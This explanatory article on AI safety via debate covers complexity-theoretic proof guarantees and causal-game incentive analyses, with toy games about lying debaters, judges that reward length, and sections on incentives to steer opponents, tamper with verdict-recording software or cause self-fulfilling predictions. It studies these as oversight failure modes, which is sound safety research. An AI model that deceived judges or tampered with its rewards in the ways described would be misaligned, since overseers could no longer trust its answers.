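# Complexity-Theoretic Guarantees and Causal-Game Incentive Analyses of AI Debate

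## The debate game, proof guarantees and causal games

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that a human supervisor cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge weaker than either of them, and the system that persuades the judge earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to follow.

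Theorists have studied AI debate in two ways, both starting from the same simple game. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, prove that an honest debater can win under certain rules. Others model the debate as a causal game, a graph showing who makes each decision, what information they have and what reward they receive, and ask what each debater gains by influencing the judge.

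### The game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge who has followed the exchange picks the winner. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains what the other loses, so neither benefits from going easy on the other. A debate protocol is the full set of rules, including who speaks when, what the judge checks, and how the reward is determined.

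Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Alaska now looks right, until Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind. Feeling certain is not a signal for the judge to stop, because here the judge could have felt certain of Bali and then of Alaska.

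Alice may not change her answer. If she drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule helps a debate settle the question by following a single branch of argument, though it would be odd in a conversation between people, who are supposed to learn from each other. The full case for any destination is a tree of points, objections and replies far too large for a person to read. With perfect play, one branch is enough, provided the judge can rank any two destinations. Alice can then win only by opening with the best destination, because Bob would answer any other with a better one.

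Each debater chooses its own answer, so both may give the same one. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

The case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can when neither can gain by changing strategy, that ordinary self-play training will get close to that state, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

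The evidence in "AI Safety via Debate" comes from a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, but the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. With four pixels, dropping the rule cut the honest side's wins from 85.2% to 59.7%. How hard it is to lie therefore depends a good deal on the protocol. The debaters also had no way to fake a pixel, whereas a debater in ordinary language can assert anything.

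### What a proof guarantees

A proof needs exact definitions of "question", "judge" and "the honest side wins", and complexity theory provides them. A question becomes an instance of a decision problem, which asks whether something belongs to a given set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses the primes as an example, where asking whether 91 is prime means asking whether 91 belongs to the set of prime numbers. Theorists write each input x as a string of bits and call the set of inputs whose correct answer is "yes" a language, L.

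Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and proved that optimal debaters before such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n bits. Theorists treat such algorithms as feasible, and algorithms whose running time doubles with every extra bit as infeasible on large inputs. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the prime numbers of up to n bits is one such problem. An algorithm can check all 2ⁿ candidates one at a time, which takes exponentially long but requires storing little more than the current candidate and the running total.

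An ordinary algorithm is a poor stand-in for common sense or taste, so later work adds an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the oracle to represent human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results. A debater's query to the oracle represents a prediction of what a person would say, based on what the model has already learned, while a judge's query represents a real question to a human rater. The number of judge queries therefore measures the human labour that the protocol requires. The oracle may also be random, giving different answers to the same question on different occasions, which is closer to how people behave.

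The black box also helps explain why the method uses two debaters. Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. That theorem fails in general once the computation can consult a black box, because its proof relies on the computation's internal structure, and that structure is inaccessible in a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two provers compete.

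The guarantee has two parts, completeness and soundness. Suppose Alice defends the answer "yes" and Bob disputes it. Completeness requires that if "yes" is correct, an honest Alice can persuade the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that if "yes" is wrong, an honest Bob can keep the probability that the judge accepts it to at most s, whatever Alice does. The 2023 definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. The gap between c and s can be modest, because repeating the debate widens it. If an honest Alice wins each debate with probability 0.6, and the judge takes the majority verdict of 101 debates with fresh random choices, she wins about 98% of the time. A dishonest Alice who wins each debate with probability 0.4 wins the majority about 2% of the time.

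Definitions differ in what counts as winning and in how they limit computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge output any number between −1 and 1, so completeness and soundness become bounds on Alice's expected payoff. Its soundness bound holds on average over many questions rather than for each one. The 2023 definition sets a time limit for honest debaters but none for a dishonest opponent.

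### What a causal game contains

A causal game describes a strategic situation as a graph. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), the graph has chance nodes, whose values nature or some fixed process determines; decision nodes, whose values an agent chooses; and utility nodes, which record what each agent receives. The paper's running example is a job market in which a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm decides whether to offer the worker a job. The worker's temperament, hard-working or lazy, is a chance node, and the worker and the firm each have a utility node.

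An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node, called an information link, marks something the agent can observe before choosing. The firm sees the worker's education but not the worker's temperament, so the graph has an arrow to the hiring decision from the university decision but not from temperament.

The parameters supply the numbers that the arrows leave out: the probability that a worker is hard-working, the payoff of 5 that the worker gets from a job offer, and the cost of university (1 for a hard-working worker, 2 for a lazy one). A decision node has no parameters. Instead, its owner supplies a policy, which assigns a probability to each available choice for every combination of things the owner might observe. Once every agent has a policy, the graph becomes an ordinary probability model. The probability of any full course of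 events is the product of the probabilities at each node, and from these products one can compute each agent's expected payoff. The graph counts as causal if, for every set of policies, it also correctly predicts what happens when someone outside the game forces a variable to take a given value.

Such an intervention can come before or after the agents settle on their policies, and the timing matters. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working and that a lottery with even odds decides who goes to university. If the firm knows about the lottery when it chooses its hiring policy, a degree carries no information about temperament. The firm's best policy is then to offer everyone a job, and Hammond and colleagues calculate that the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. If the firm has already settled on hiring only graduates and doesn't know about the lottery, the same payoffs give the worker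 an expected 1.75. In debate, the corresponding difference is whether the judge's rule changes before training or after the debaters have settled on their policies.

Researchers use graphs like these to find an agent's incentives, meaning the variables it could benefit from influencing. A published influence diagram of debate models the debaters and their judge this way.

### Four ways of playing one table

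Game theorists use solution concepts to predict how the debaters will play, since neither the definition of soundness nor the graph determines this. Four solution concepts recur in work on debate, and a small invented game shows how they differ. Alice either answers truthfully or lies, and Bob either challenges her answer or concedes. The table gives Alice's payoff, and Bob's is the negative of hers.

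| | Bob challenges | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth** | 1 | 0 |
| **Alice lies** | −2 | 1 |

If Alice tells the truth, Bob loses a point for challenging her, and the game is a draw if he agrees. If Alice lies, she loses two points if Bob challenges her and gains one if he doesn't. As a causal game, the debate has a decision node and a utility node for each debater, and a chance node for the judge's verdict. The numbers in the table follow from the parameters.

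A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the first version of the game, there is no information link from Alice's decision to Bob's, so Bob has to choose without knowing whether Alice has lied. No pair of definite choices is stable. If Alice always tells the truth, Bob prefers to concede, but if Bob always concedes, Alice prefers to lie. If she always lies, he prefers to challenge, and then she prefers the truth again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which choose at random with fixed probabilities. If Alice tells the truth with probability p, she expects 3p − 2 against a challenge and 1 − p against a concession, and these are equal at p = 3/4. The same calculation for Bob has him challenge a quarter of the time. Alice then expects 1/4 of a point per debate and lies in one debate out of four, and three of every sixteen debates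 end with an unchallenged lie. A Nash equilibrium is therefore not necessarily honest, and whether all equilibria of debate are honest depends on the payoffs and on what Bob can see.

If we add the information link and keep the payoffs the same, Bob knows whether the answer is a lie before he replies. His strategy now specifies one reply to the truth and one to a lie. Each possible answer starts a subgame, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Bob's best reply to the truth is to concede, which gives Alice 0, and his best reply to a lie is to challenge, which gives her −2. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, Alice therefore always tells the truth.

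Not every Nash equilibrium of this second version is subgame-perfect. Suppose Bob plans to concede when Alice tells the truth and to challenge only half the time when she lies. Lying would then give Alice −0.5 on average, so she still tells the truth, and Bob loses nothing by this plan because she never lies. But if she did lie, he would do better to challenge her with certainty. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, explain that subgame perfection is valuable because it rules out non-credible threats, which are plans that a rational player would have no reason to carry out when the time came.

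In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, a follower observes it and responds as well as possible, and the leader picks the strategy that does best given that response. The follower sees the leader's strategy, but not necessarily the leader's move. When Alice leads in the version without the link and can commit only to a definite choice, she commits to the truth and gets 0. If she can commit to probabilities, she commits to telling the truth three times out of four. Bob then knows the odds but not whether this particular answer is a lie, so he can at best hold her payoff to 1/4.

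That is the Nash value again. The two match because, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out, the leader's best mixed strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are exactly her Nash strategies. Both maximize the payoff she can guarantee. Without mixing, the order of commitment matters. Alice gets 0 if she commits first but 1 if Bob does, because she can then tell the truth if he is certain to challenge and lie if he is certain to concede. Theorems about debate often limit the debaters to a set of strategies, such as those that a system of a certain size can compute. If that set excludes mixed strategies, the two concepts can give different results. This follows from the definitions but is not a published result.

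A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. Alice has none in this table, since she does better by telling the truth if Bob challenges and by lying if he concedes. If the judge gave no reward for unchallenged lies, so that a lie Bob lets pass earned her 0 instead of 1, telling the truth would become dominant. With the original numbers and the information link in place, Bob has a dominant strategy, which is to challenge lies and concede to the truth. Alice still has none, because lying is better for her if Bob concedes to everything.

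Dominance is close but not identical to completeness and soundness. A strategy that wins for certain against every opponent is dominant, but one that wins with probability at least 0.6 against every opponent may not be, because another strategy might do much better against a weak opponent. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which the honest side wins for certain or with overwhelming probability, and on that basis they call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. They contrast it with the 2025 prover-estimator protocol, whose soundness theorem guarantees that some Bob beats each dishonest Alice, but not that the same Bob beats all of them. They judge training to be much more stable when it aims at dominant strategies rather than Stackelberg equilibria.

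### Three questions for any result about debate

Most proofs assume that the judge applies the rules without error, and Li and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgement as a black-box oracle. An answer is then correct if it matches the oracle, so an error shared by all human judgement doesn't count as an error. In a causal game, the parameters specify the judge's behaviour, and they may describe a good judge or a gullible one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts alone, some of which may be wrong. It shows that, on some problems, the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but every learner makes at least on the order of d times k mistakes when k of the verdicts are wrong.

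The debaters' computing power matters because an honest strategy is useless to a debater who cannot carry it out, and a flaw that would take Bob a billion years to find makes no practical difference. A causal graph has no node for computational effort, but a modeller can remove an information link to represent a lie that Bob cannot recognise or, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, let agents settle for a payoff within some small margin of the best one. Lechner and colleagues doubt that computation is the right measure, because they expect an AI's advantage over people to come at least as much from what it has learned about the world.

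Completeness and soundness establish that a good strategy exists, but the debaters still have to learn it in training, from verdicts on a limited number of debates and against an opponent who is changing at the same time. Lechner and colleagues stress that a winning strategy can exist without any guarantee that a learner will find it.

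## The influence diagram of debate and what follows from it

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper, represents debate and a range of other proposals for safe AI as influence diagrams. Before debate, it covers several question-answering systems that can learn only if someone can check their answers. If a user asked such a system how to keep the climate healthy for the next hundred years, they would have to follow the advice for a century before they could check it and give a reward, and bad advice could do great damage in the meantime. In a debate, the user can reward the more convincing system straight away.

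### Nodes and arrows

The diagram has chance nodes for the question and the user's judgement, a decision node for each statement, and a utility node for each system's reward. The table lists the nodes, and the arrows that the rules imply, for a debate in which Alice and Bob take turns and speak twice each.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Question | chance | – |
| Alice's first statement | decision | question |
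| Bob's first statement | decision | question, Alice's first statement |
| Alice's second statement | decision | question, both first statements |
| Bob's second statement | decision | question, all three earlier statements |
| Judgement | chance | question, all four statements |
| Alice's reward | utility | judgement |
| Bob's reward | utility | judgement |

If the debaters write their opening statements at the same time, the arrow from Alice's opening to Bob's disappears.

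The debate diagram has no node for the true answer. The same paper's diagram of supervised learning, in which a system trains on questions with known answers, includes such a node, and the system is marked against it. In the debate diagram, the user's judgement takes its place. Everitt and colleagues accept that there is "no guarantee that the winning answer is correct", though they consider debate a powerful way for the user to find flaws in a proposal. How often true statements win depends on the probabilities attached to the judgement node. A modeller could add a node for the truth, but would still have to specify how the judgement depends on it.

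The diagram also leaves out how capable the debaters are. Its creators treat a system as an agent that maximizes its reward whenever doing so predicts the system's behaviour well, even after training, when the system no longer receives reward but still acts as if it did. They acknowledge that concerns about bounded rationality, the limits on what a real system can work out, do not feature prominently in this kind of analysis.

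### The path criterion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for identifying incentives from such a graph. In one example, a system recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. The system may therefore get more reward by changing the user's opinions, for instance by stirring up strong emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

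Their term for this is an instrumental control incentive, and its definition uses a hypothetical. Let U be the agent's total reward, X the variable in question and o whatever the agent observes before deciding. Imagine that the agent makes its actual decision, but that X takes the value it would have had if the agent had decided differently, and let U′ be the resulting reward. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision gives

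E[U′ | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Suppose Alice has made her best possible statement in a debate. We keep that statement in the transcript but replace the verdict with the one the judge would have given had she said something else. If this changes her expected reward, she has a control incentive on the verdict.

A graph admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to one of the agent's utility nodes. "Admits" means that at least one choice of parameters for the graph produces the incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved this graphical criterion sound and complete, in a sense unrelated to the soundness and completeness of a debate protocol. Soundness means that a graph without such a path has no incentive under any parameters, and completeness means that a graph with one has an incentive under some parameters, though not necessarily all.

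Applied to Alice's first statement in the table, the criterion gives these results:

- **The judgement.** A path runs from her statement through the judgement to her reward, so the graph admits an incentive to influence the verdict.
- **Bob's replies.** Her statement affects what Bob says, which affects the judgement. The graph therefore admits an incentive to steer him, perhaps by luring him into spending one of his two statements on a side issue.
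- **The question.** No arrow leads into it, so she has no control incentive on it.
- **Bob's reward.** No arrow leaves a utility node, so there is no control incentive here either, even though every win for Alice is a loss for Bob. The definition ignores side effects, including those that every optimal policy would produce.

A control incentive is also different from an intention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. The same kind of path test works for both, so a path through Bob's reply does not show whether Alice is trying to distract him.

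The 2021 theorem covers graphs with a single decision, whereas a debate has several decisions and two decision-makers. To apply the theorem, an analyst must pick one statement and hold fixed the policies behind all the others, including Alice's own later statements. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes how fixing an agent's policy turns its decision node into a chance node whose probabilities come from the policy. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues did something similar for a game in which a robot must learn what a human wants by watching the human act. They treated the earlier actions as already taken, which left one decision by the robot, and then found a path from that decision through the next state of the world to the reward.

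Any incentive found this way depends on the policies held fixed. If Bob's policy is to repeat one sentence whatever he hears, Alice gains nothing by trying to steer him, even though the path is still in the diagram. Hammond and colleagues leave a general theory of incentives for several agents to future work and warn that the extension is not trivial. For example, extra information never hurts a lone decision-maker, but it can hurt a player whose opponents know the player has it.

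### Two judges with one graph

The following example is derived from these definitions and is not a published result. Alice and Bob debate whether 91 is prime. Each submits one statement without seeing the other's, choosing either a short truth, "91 = 7 × 13", or a long falsehood, a page of invented number theory concluding that 91 is prime. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If both submit the same kind of statement, the judge tosses a coin, so each expects 0.

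One possible judge does the multiplication and rewards the correct claim. Another rewards the longer statement. The table shows Alice's expected reward with each judge.

| Alice's statement | Bob's statement | Checking judge | Length judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 1 | −1 |
| false | true | −1 | 1 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 |

Telling the truth is a dominant strategy for both debaters with the checking judge, and both tell it in the only Nash equilibrium. With the length judge, lying is dominant, and the only equilibrium is for both debaters to lie.

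The graph is the same for the checking judge and the length judge. The question leads to both statements, the question and the statements lead to the judgement, and the judgement leads to the rewards. If Bob's policy is fixed at the truth under the checking judge, or at the falsehood under the length judge, Alice's best statement matches Bob's and gives her 0. Replacing the verdict with the one the other kind of statement would have earned gives her −1, so she has a control incentive on the verdict worth one point in both cases. The definition of a control incentive only requires the two rewards to differ ("≠"), so it shows that the verdict matters to Alice but not which kind of statement wins it.

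Real judges fall between the two. Suppose the judge checks the claims with probability q and otherwise goes by length. Against a liar, a truthful debater wins with probability q and has an expected payoff of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Telling the truth is dominant if q is above one half, and lying is dominant if q is below it. At one half, both statements earn the same, so Alice's control incentive vanishes even though the path remains. This is why completeness guarantees only that an incentive exists for some parameters.

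In this game, q > 1/2 is the completeness threshold from the 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The graph doesn't show whether this condition holds, because q is a parameter of the judgement node, so no argument from the graph alone can establish that the correct answer wins. A proof has to assume something about how the judge decides, and the complexity theorists assume that the judge follows a specified algorithm.

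Everitt and colleagues recognise that because their results hold even when nobody knows the quantitative relationships between variables, the results cannot help with subtler comparisons, such as which of two incentives is stronger. The outcome of a debate depends on that comparison when the judge sometimes checks and sometimes goes by length.

### Removing a path

For the system that recommends posts, they suggest rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of actual clicks. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions but keeps the path through predicted clicks, so the system still has an incentive to find posts the user would like. It works only if the model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions.

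A designer of debate cannot do the same with the judgement, because it is the only route from a statement to a reward. Honest persuasion depends on it as much as dishonest persuasion does, and without it the debaters would have no reason to argue well. However, the designer can look for narrower routes inside it. Modellers can split one node into several, as the 2019 paper notes, so a statement's length can have its own node, separate from its content.

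Suppose a new rule makes every statement exactly 200 words long. This removes the arrow from Alice's decision to the length of her statement, and so removes any incentive to win by length. The length judge now always sees a tie and tosses a coin. A truthful debater facing a liar before the judge who checks with probability q now expects q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, instead of 2q − 1. Truth is therefore dominant for any q above zero, rather than only for q above one half. The designer can make this change without knowing q.

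A missing path removes an incentive because, if there is no path from the decision through X to the reward, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward. In the first case, X would have had the same value whatever the agent decided, so replacing it changes nothing. In the second, replacing X does not change the reward. Either way, U′ equals U in every possible state of the world, so their averages are also equal.

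Everitt and colleagues state this part of the proof for any policy, optimal or not. This implies, though they do not say so, that a debater gains nothing by influencing X, however much computing power it has and however badly it plays. The argument also holds for every policy Bob might have, because each one turns the debate into another single-decision model on the same graph.

Where a path does exist, real debaters may lack the computing power to find a winning statement, and so behave as though the path were absent. A more powerful system could start to use the path, so an incentive may not show up in behaviour until the debaters are capable enough. Results showing that an incentive is absent still hold if the debaters' abilities change.

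The 2019 paper illustrates self-fulfilling prophecies with a system that is rewarded for predicting share prices correctly. If traders trust the system, it can predict that a company will be worthless within a week, cause the company's collapse and collect the reward. The path runs from the answer through the world to the reward. One published remedy is to reward the system according to what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. The debate diagram has no such path, because the user gives the reward before the outcome is known. A debater therefore has no control incentive on the share price, however well it understands markets. It might still win by arguing that the user's belief in the prediction would make the prediction true, but that gives it an incentive to persuade the user, not to make the company fail. The path returns if the user waits a week and corrects the reward to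 match the outcome.

These conclusions depend on the graph being accurate. Everitt and colleagues show how easily an ordinary model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, can omit an arrow. The usual diagram treats the rule for computing rewards as unchangeable, but a physical system computes them, and an agent might be able to tamper with it. Adding a node for the rule at each point in time reveals a path from the agent's actions through the rule to its reward. A debater might likewise find a way to alter the software that records verdicts. Although greater ability cannot create an incentive where no path exists, it can help a system find a path that the modeller missed.

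Removing a debater's incentive to cause an effect does not rule out the effect. A debater with nothing to gain from a fall in the share price may still cause one as a side effect of winning.

### Decision rules and subgames

The single-decision theorem requires Bob's policy to stay fixed, but in training each debater adapts to the other. The causal games of Hammond and colleagues represent this adaptation with extra nodes. Every decision node gets a decision-rule node, whose value is the policy used there. Every other node gets a parameter node, which holds that node's probabilities or payoffs. An arrow into a decision-rule node means that the agent's choice of policy depends on the node where the arrow starts. The modeller also specifies how agents choose their policies, for example by always playing a best response.

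With two judges, the judgement's parameter node has an arrow to each debater's decision-rule node. Suppose both debaters have trained under the checking judge and always tell the truth. If the length judge then takes over without further training, they keep telling the truth and each still wins half the time, so the results don't show the change. If the length judge takes over before training, both learn to lie, and each again wins half the time.

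Decision-rule nodes also show that a missing path can rule out influence within one debate but not over the course of training. When Alice and Bob write at the same time, her statement cannot affect his, but his best policy can depend on hers. In the earlier game where Bob cannot see whether Alice has lied, he should challenge if she lies more than a quarter of the time and concede if she lies less often, so an arrow runs from her decision-rule node to his. If training rewarded Alice for her results over many debates, she might gain by lying rarely at first so that Bob learned to concede.

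The same arrows show which parts of a game can be solved separately. If Bob sees Alice's answer before he replies, and we assume only that each debater plays a best response, as in a Nash equilibrium, then arrows run in both directions between their decision-rule nodes. Alice's best answer depends on how Bob would reply. Bob's best responses also depend on Alice's policy, because a careless plan for answering lies doesn't lower his payoff if she never lies.

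Subgame perfection rules out such careless plans. Bob's best reply to a particular lie does not depend on how often Alice lies, so the arrow from her decision-rule node to his disappears. Bob's reply, the judgement and the rewards then form a subgame. An analyst can solve this subgame and then work back to Alice's answer.

This separation can fail if Alice knows something that Bob does not. Suppose she cites a letter that the judge will look for, and only she knows whether it exists. Bob has to estimate from her policy whether the letter is real, so his best reply depends on that policy again. The firm in the job market has the same problem when it infers a worker's temperament from a degree, and that game has no subgame smaller than the whole. But private knowledge does not always prevent a separate solution. Hammond and colleagues consider a variant in which the firm cares only about the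 degree. The firm still cannot see the worker's temperament, so the usual game tree has no smaller subgames. The causal graph has several, because temperament no longer affects the firm's payoff.

In the debate diagram, both debaters see the question and the whole transcript, so neither forgets anything it has seen or said. Hammond and colleagues proved that a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists under this condition, so every debate of this form has one, including debates before the length judge, where the debaters may well lie.

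Another refinement, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, accounts for mistakes. Each player's strategy must be the limit of strategies that remain best responses when every player has a small chance of making any possible move by accident. In the 2023 paper's example, one warehouse robot chooses whether to move quickly, at the risk of breaking something, and another chooses whether to patrol and repair breakages, at the risk of getting in the way. If the second robot patrols only when the first moves quickly, the first robot's expected payoff is 2 at either speed, and moving slowly is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But if the second robot occasionally makes the wrong choice, the first robot's expected payoff is slightly above 2 for moving quickly and slightly below 2 for moving slowly, so only moving quickly is part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

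Honesty in debate can be fragile in the same way. Suppose Alice always earns 0 for telling the truth, 0 for a lie that Bob challenges, and 1 for a lie that he misses. If Bob challenges every lie, she has no reason to prefer lying, and honesty is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If he misses each lie with probability ε, however small, lying earns her ε on average, and honesty is no longer a best response. It becomes one again if she loses k for each lie he catches, where k is greater than ε/(1 − ε). In the earlier game where Bob sees the answer, Alice loses two points for a challenged lie, so telling the truth remains her best choice as long as he misses fewer than two-thirds of her lies.

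## Unlimited debaters: the PSPACE result and what each side can see

Bob never misses a lie if nothing limits his computing power. Irving and colleagues assume both debaters have unlimited computing power, limit only the judge to polynomial time, and work out which questions a debate can settle. The answer depends on how many times the debaters speak and on what each can see and remember, a factor complexity theorists studied in the 1990s.

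### From judging alone to a full debate

Let H be the judge, a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a question q and all the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Without debaters, the judge computes H(q) and can solve only problems in P, the problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning from known answers.

Now suppose one system offers the judge a piece of evidence x, called a witness, to check. The answer is "yes" if there is some x for which H(q, x) = 1, written ∃x H(q, x). Problems of this form make up the class NP. One example is deciding whether a school can fit its exams into five days without clashes. Finding a timetable may take a very long search, but checking one is quick. This is analogous to reinforcement learning, where people cannot do a task themselves but can rate the result.

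Some claims have no witness that a judge could check alone. Suppose Alice claims that a smaller circuit can do the same job as an existing one. She can present the smaller circuit, but with 100 input wires the judge would have to test it on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, about 10³⁰. If the circuits differ on some input, Bob can name it, and the judge only has to run both circuits on that input. Alice wins if she has a move x that holds up against every reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Such problems form Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further move adds a quantifier (∃ for Alice, ∀ for Bob), so a debate with a fixed number of moves n reaches level n.

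If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, provided the judge's algorithm suits the problem. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem already shows that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … of polynomial length.

The proof of the textbook theorem works by repeated halving. A computer whose entire state fits in 100 bits has at most 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so any computation it finishes takes at most about 10³⁰ steps. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes down the state it reaches halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation does not go as she says, and Bob names that half. She then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge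 can check. The computation can be exponentially long because each round halves the part in dispute, but its memory has to be polynomial because Alice must fit a complete state into one statement.

A debate of this kind cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out who wins under optimal play by trying every possible debate one at a time, storing little more than the current transcript.

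The mathematical result was already known. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) credits Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer with proving in 1981 that PSPACE is the class of problems that two unlimited players can settle by arguing before a polynomial-time referee. Irving and colleagues reinterpreted the referee as a human supervisor and the players as AI systems trained by self-play.

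Completeness and soundness are both perfect. The judge makes no random choices and the debaters take turns, so one side always has a winning strategy. An honest Alice wins with probability 1 if her claim is true, and she wins with probability 0 against an honest Bob if it is false. The proof does not depend on how H works, so it still holds when H consults a black box that represents human judgement. The single-prover theorem for PSPACE does not carry over to that setting.

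Irving and colleagues nevertheless call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to mean that, in principle, the debaters' abilities and the quality of their training limit the method, rather than the judge's weakness. Lechner and colleagues add that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones, because ordinary or quantum computers could in theory simulate any physical machine efficiently.

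*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which compares several proposals for training safe AI in this way, explains what it means for a proposal to reach a class. A person with polynomial time must be able to run the training so that, if the trained system is optimal, it answers every problem in the class correctly. The person need not be able to verify those answers. For example, someone who watches Bob lose a debate cannot tell from the debate alone whether Alice was right or Bob played badly. One commenter on the article objects to modelling people as polynomial-time algorithms at all, because complexity classes describe how the resources needed grow with problem size, whereas a person has fixed limits. The commenter can solve a small instance of a hard NP problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P.

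Halving also fails when a computation includes chance. If each step involves a coin toss, a dishonest Alice can choose the outcomes that suit her. If she claims 100 heads in a row, Bob can't call any single toss wrong, although the probability of the whole run is about one in 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues note that the question could specify all the random outcomes in advance, which would make the computation deterministic, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting debate.

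### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes are in a range. In a small version, the range is 0 to 15, and the judge can add and test whether one number is prime. The true count is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims 7. In each round, she splits her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob disputes the count for one half.

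| Round | Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5 and awards the debate to Bob. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but Bob could still have caught her. The judge checks that her counts for the two halves add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one half must be false too, and Bob can dispute it. If Alice says 6 and splits it truthfully, every half is correct and she wins whichever one he disputes.

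Doubling the range adds only one round. For 64-bit numbers there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ candidates, but the debate takes 64 rounds and the judge still tests a single number. Bob's task is harder than the judge's, because he must know which half is wrong in every round. If he knew only that 7 was too high and guessed each time, he would reach 15 in one debate out of 16. With 64 rounds and only one false half in each, his chance of guessing correctly every time would be about one in 10¹⁹.

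### The same debate as a causal game

As a causal game, this debate has a decision node for Alice's opening count, one for each of her four splits and one for each of Bob's four disputes. Each decision node has information links from the question and from every earlier statement. The debate is a game of perfect information, which *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) defines as one where each agent knows every agent's past decisions and observations.

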